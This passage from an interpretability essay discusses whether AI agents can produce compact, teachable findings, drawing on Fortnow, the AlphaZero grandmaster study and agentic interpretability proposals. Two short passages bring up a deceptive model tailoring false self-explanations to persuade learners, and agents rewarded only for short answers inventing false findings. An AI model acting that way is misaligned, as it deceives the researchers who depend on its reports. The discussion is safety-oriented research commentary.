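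Fortnow also describes reading an early manuscript of a famous proof as a graduate student. After many hours, Fortnow had checked every step but couldn't explain the intuition when a supervisor asked. Fortnow understood the result only years later, while working on a different proof of it. Reviewers of automated interpretability could likewise confirm every step of a long explanation without understanding the intuition behind it. They would also usually lack a proof checker, so they couldn't be sure that a simpler version was still true.

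### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In an analogous case from chess, people learned directly from a network's activations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for directions that represented chess concepts. They kept a concept only if it helped another network choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions and seemed uncommon in human games. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new ones.

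Before showing the grandmasters any of the concepts they had extracted, Schut and colleagues kept only those they could teach to a network, which stood in for a human student. Interpretability agents could use a similar test to choose a few entries from a catalogue.

The grandmasters learned each concept from examples rather than a written statement of it, so some concepts in a network may be teachable even if nobody can state them briefly. But four grandmasters are too few to measure how much the concepts helped, and they have spent most of their lives building the skills this kind of lesson requires. Chess also has clear rules and a strong program to identify good moves, while safety researchers often have no equivalent way to check whether what they have learned is true.

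### Models as teachers

*Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should teach people how the models work. During a conversation, the model would estimate what a person already understands and adapt its explanation to that. A developer and a member of the public could receive different explanations of the same behaviour. Neither would need the full catalogue, and either could ask the model for more detail.

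If a model explained findings through conversation, what counts as a short result would depend on the learner. A finding might need three sentences for someone who knows what a direction is and a long lesson for someone who doesn't. Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may be less complete than a full analysis of the network, and that a model which adapts to each person is hard to evaluate because the result depends partly on the learner.

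A model can also explain its own workings incorrectly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the 1. A deceptive model might do this on purpose, and knowing more about the learner would make its explanation more persuasive. The learner would need to test the explanation independently, for instance by predicting the effect of an ablation and then running the ablation. Conversations with models therefore seem more promising for suggesting and explaining findings than for proving that a model is safe.

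### Whether a short finding exists and whether anyone looks for it

A lack of compact findings from agents could mean that none are left to find, or that nobody has rewarded agents for finding them. The record of today's agents is weak evidence for some critics' claim that networks are too complicated to compress, because nearly all of these agents were working on labels, known circuits or benchmark scores.

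Chen and colleagues found a sign that agents sometimes miss simpler solutions. Their agents' methods became more complex during every search, and the later methods also scored higher. But among methods from the same stage of a search, the more complex ones had little or no advantage, so some of the complexity may have been unnecessary.

Checking which parts of a winning method matter would take little compute or money. If the method has eight parts, leaving out one at a time, with three training runs each, would take 24 runs of about half an hour, or 12 hours on one chip. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run. Researchers would still need interpretability experiments to find out what the important parts change inside the model.

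Human scientists have reasons to look for short results even when nobody asks for them, because they have to remember their work, explain it to colleagues and persuade others to build on it. An agent that works to raise its leaderboard score and shares its code with other agents has much less need to do any of this, so developers would have to reward short results deliberately.

Agents would also have to be allowed to report that no short finding exists, as may be true of memorised facts. An agent rewarded only for short answers will produce a false one when no true one exists. Scoring explanations by description length would reduce this pressure.
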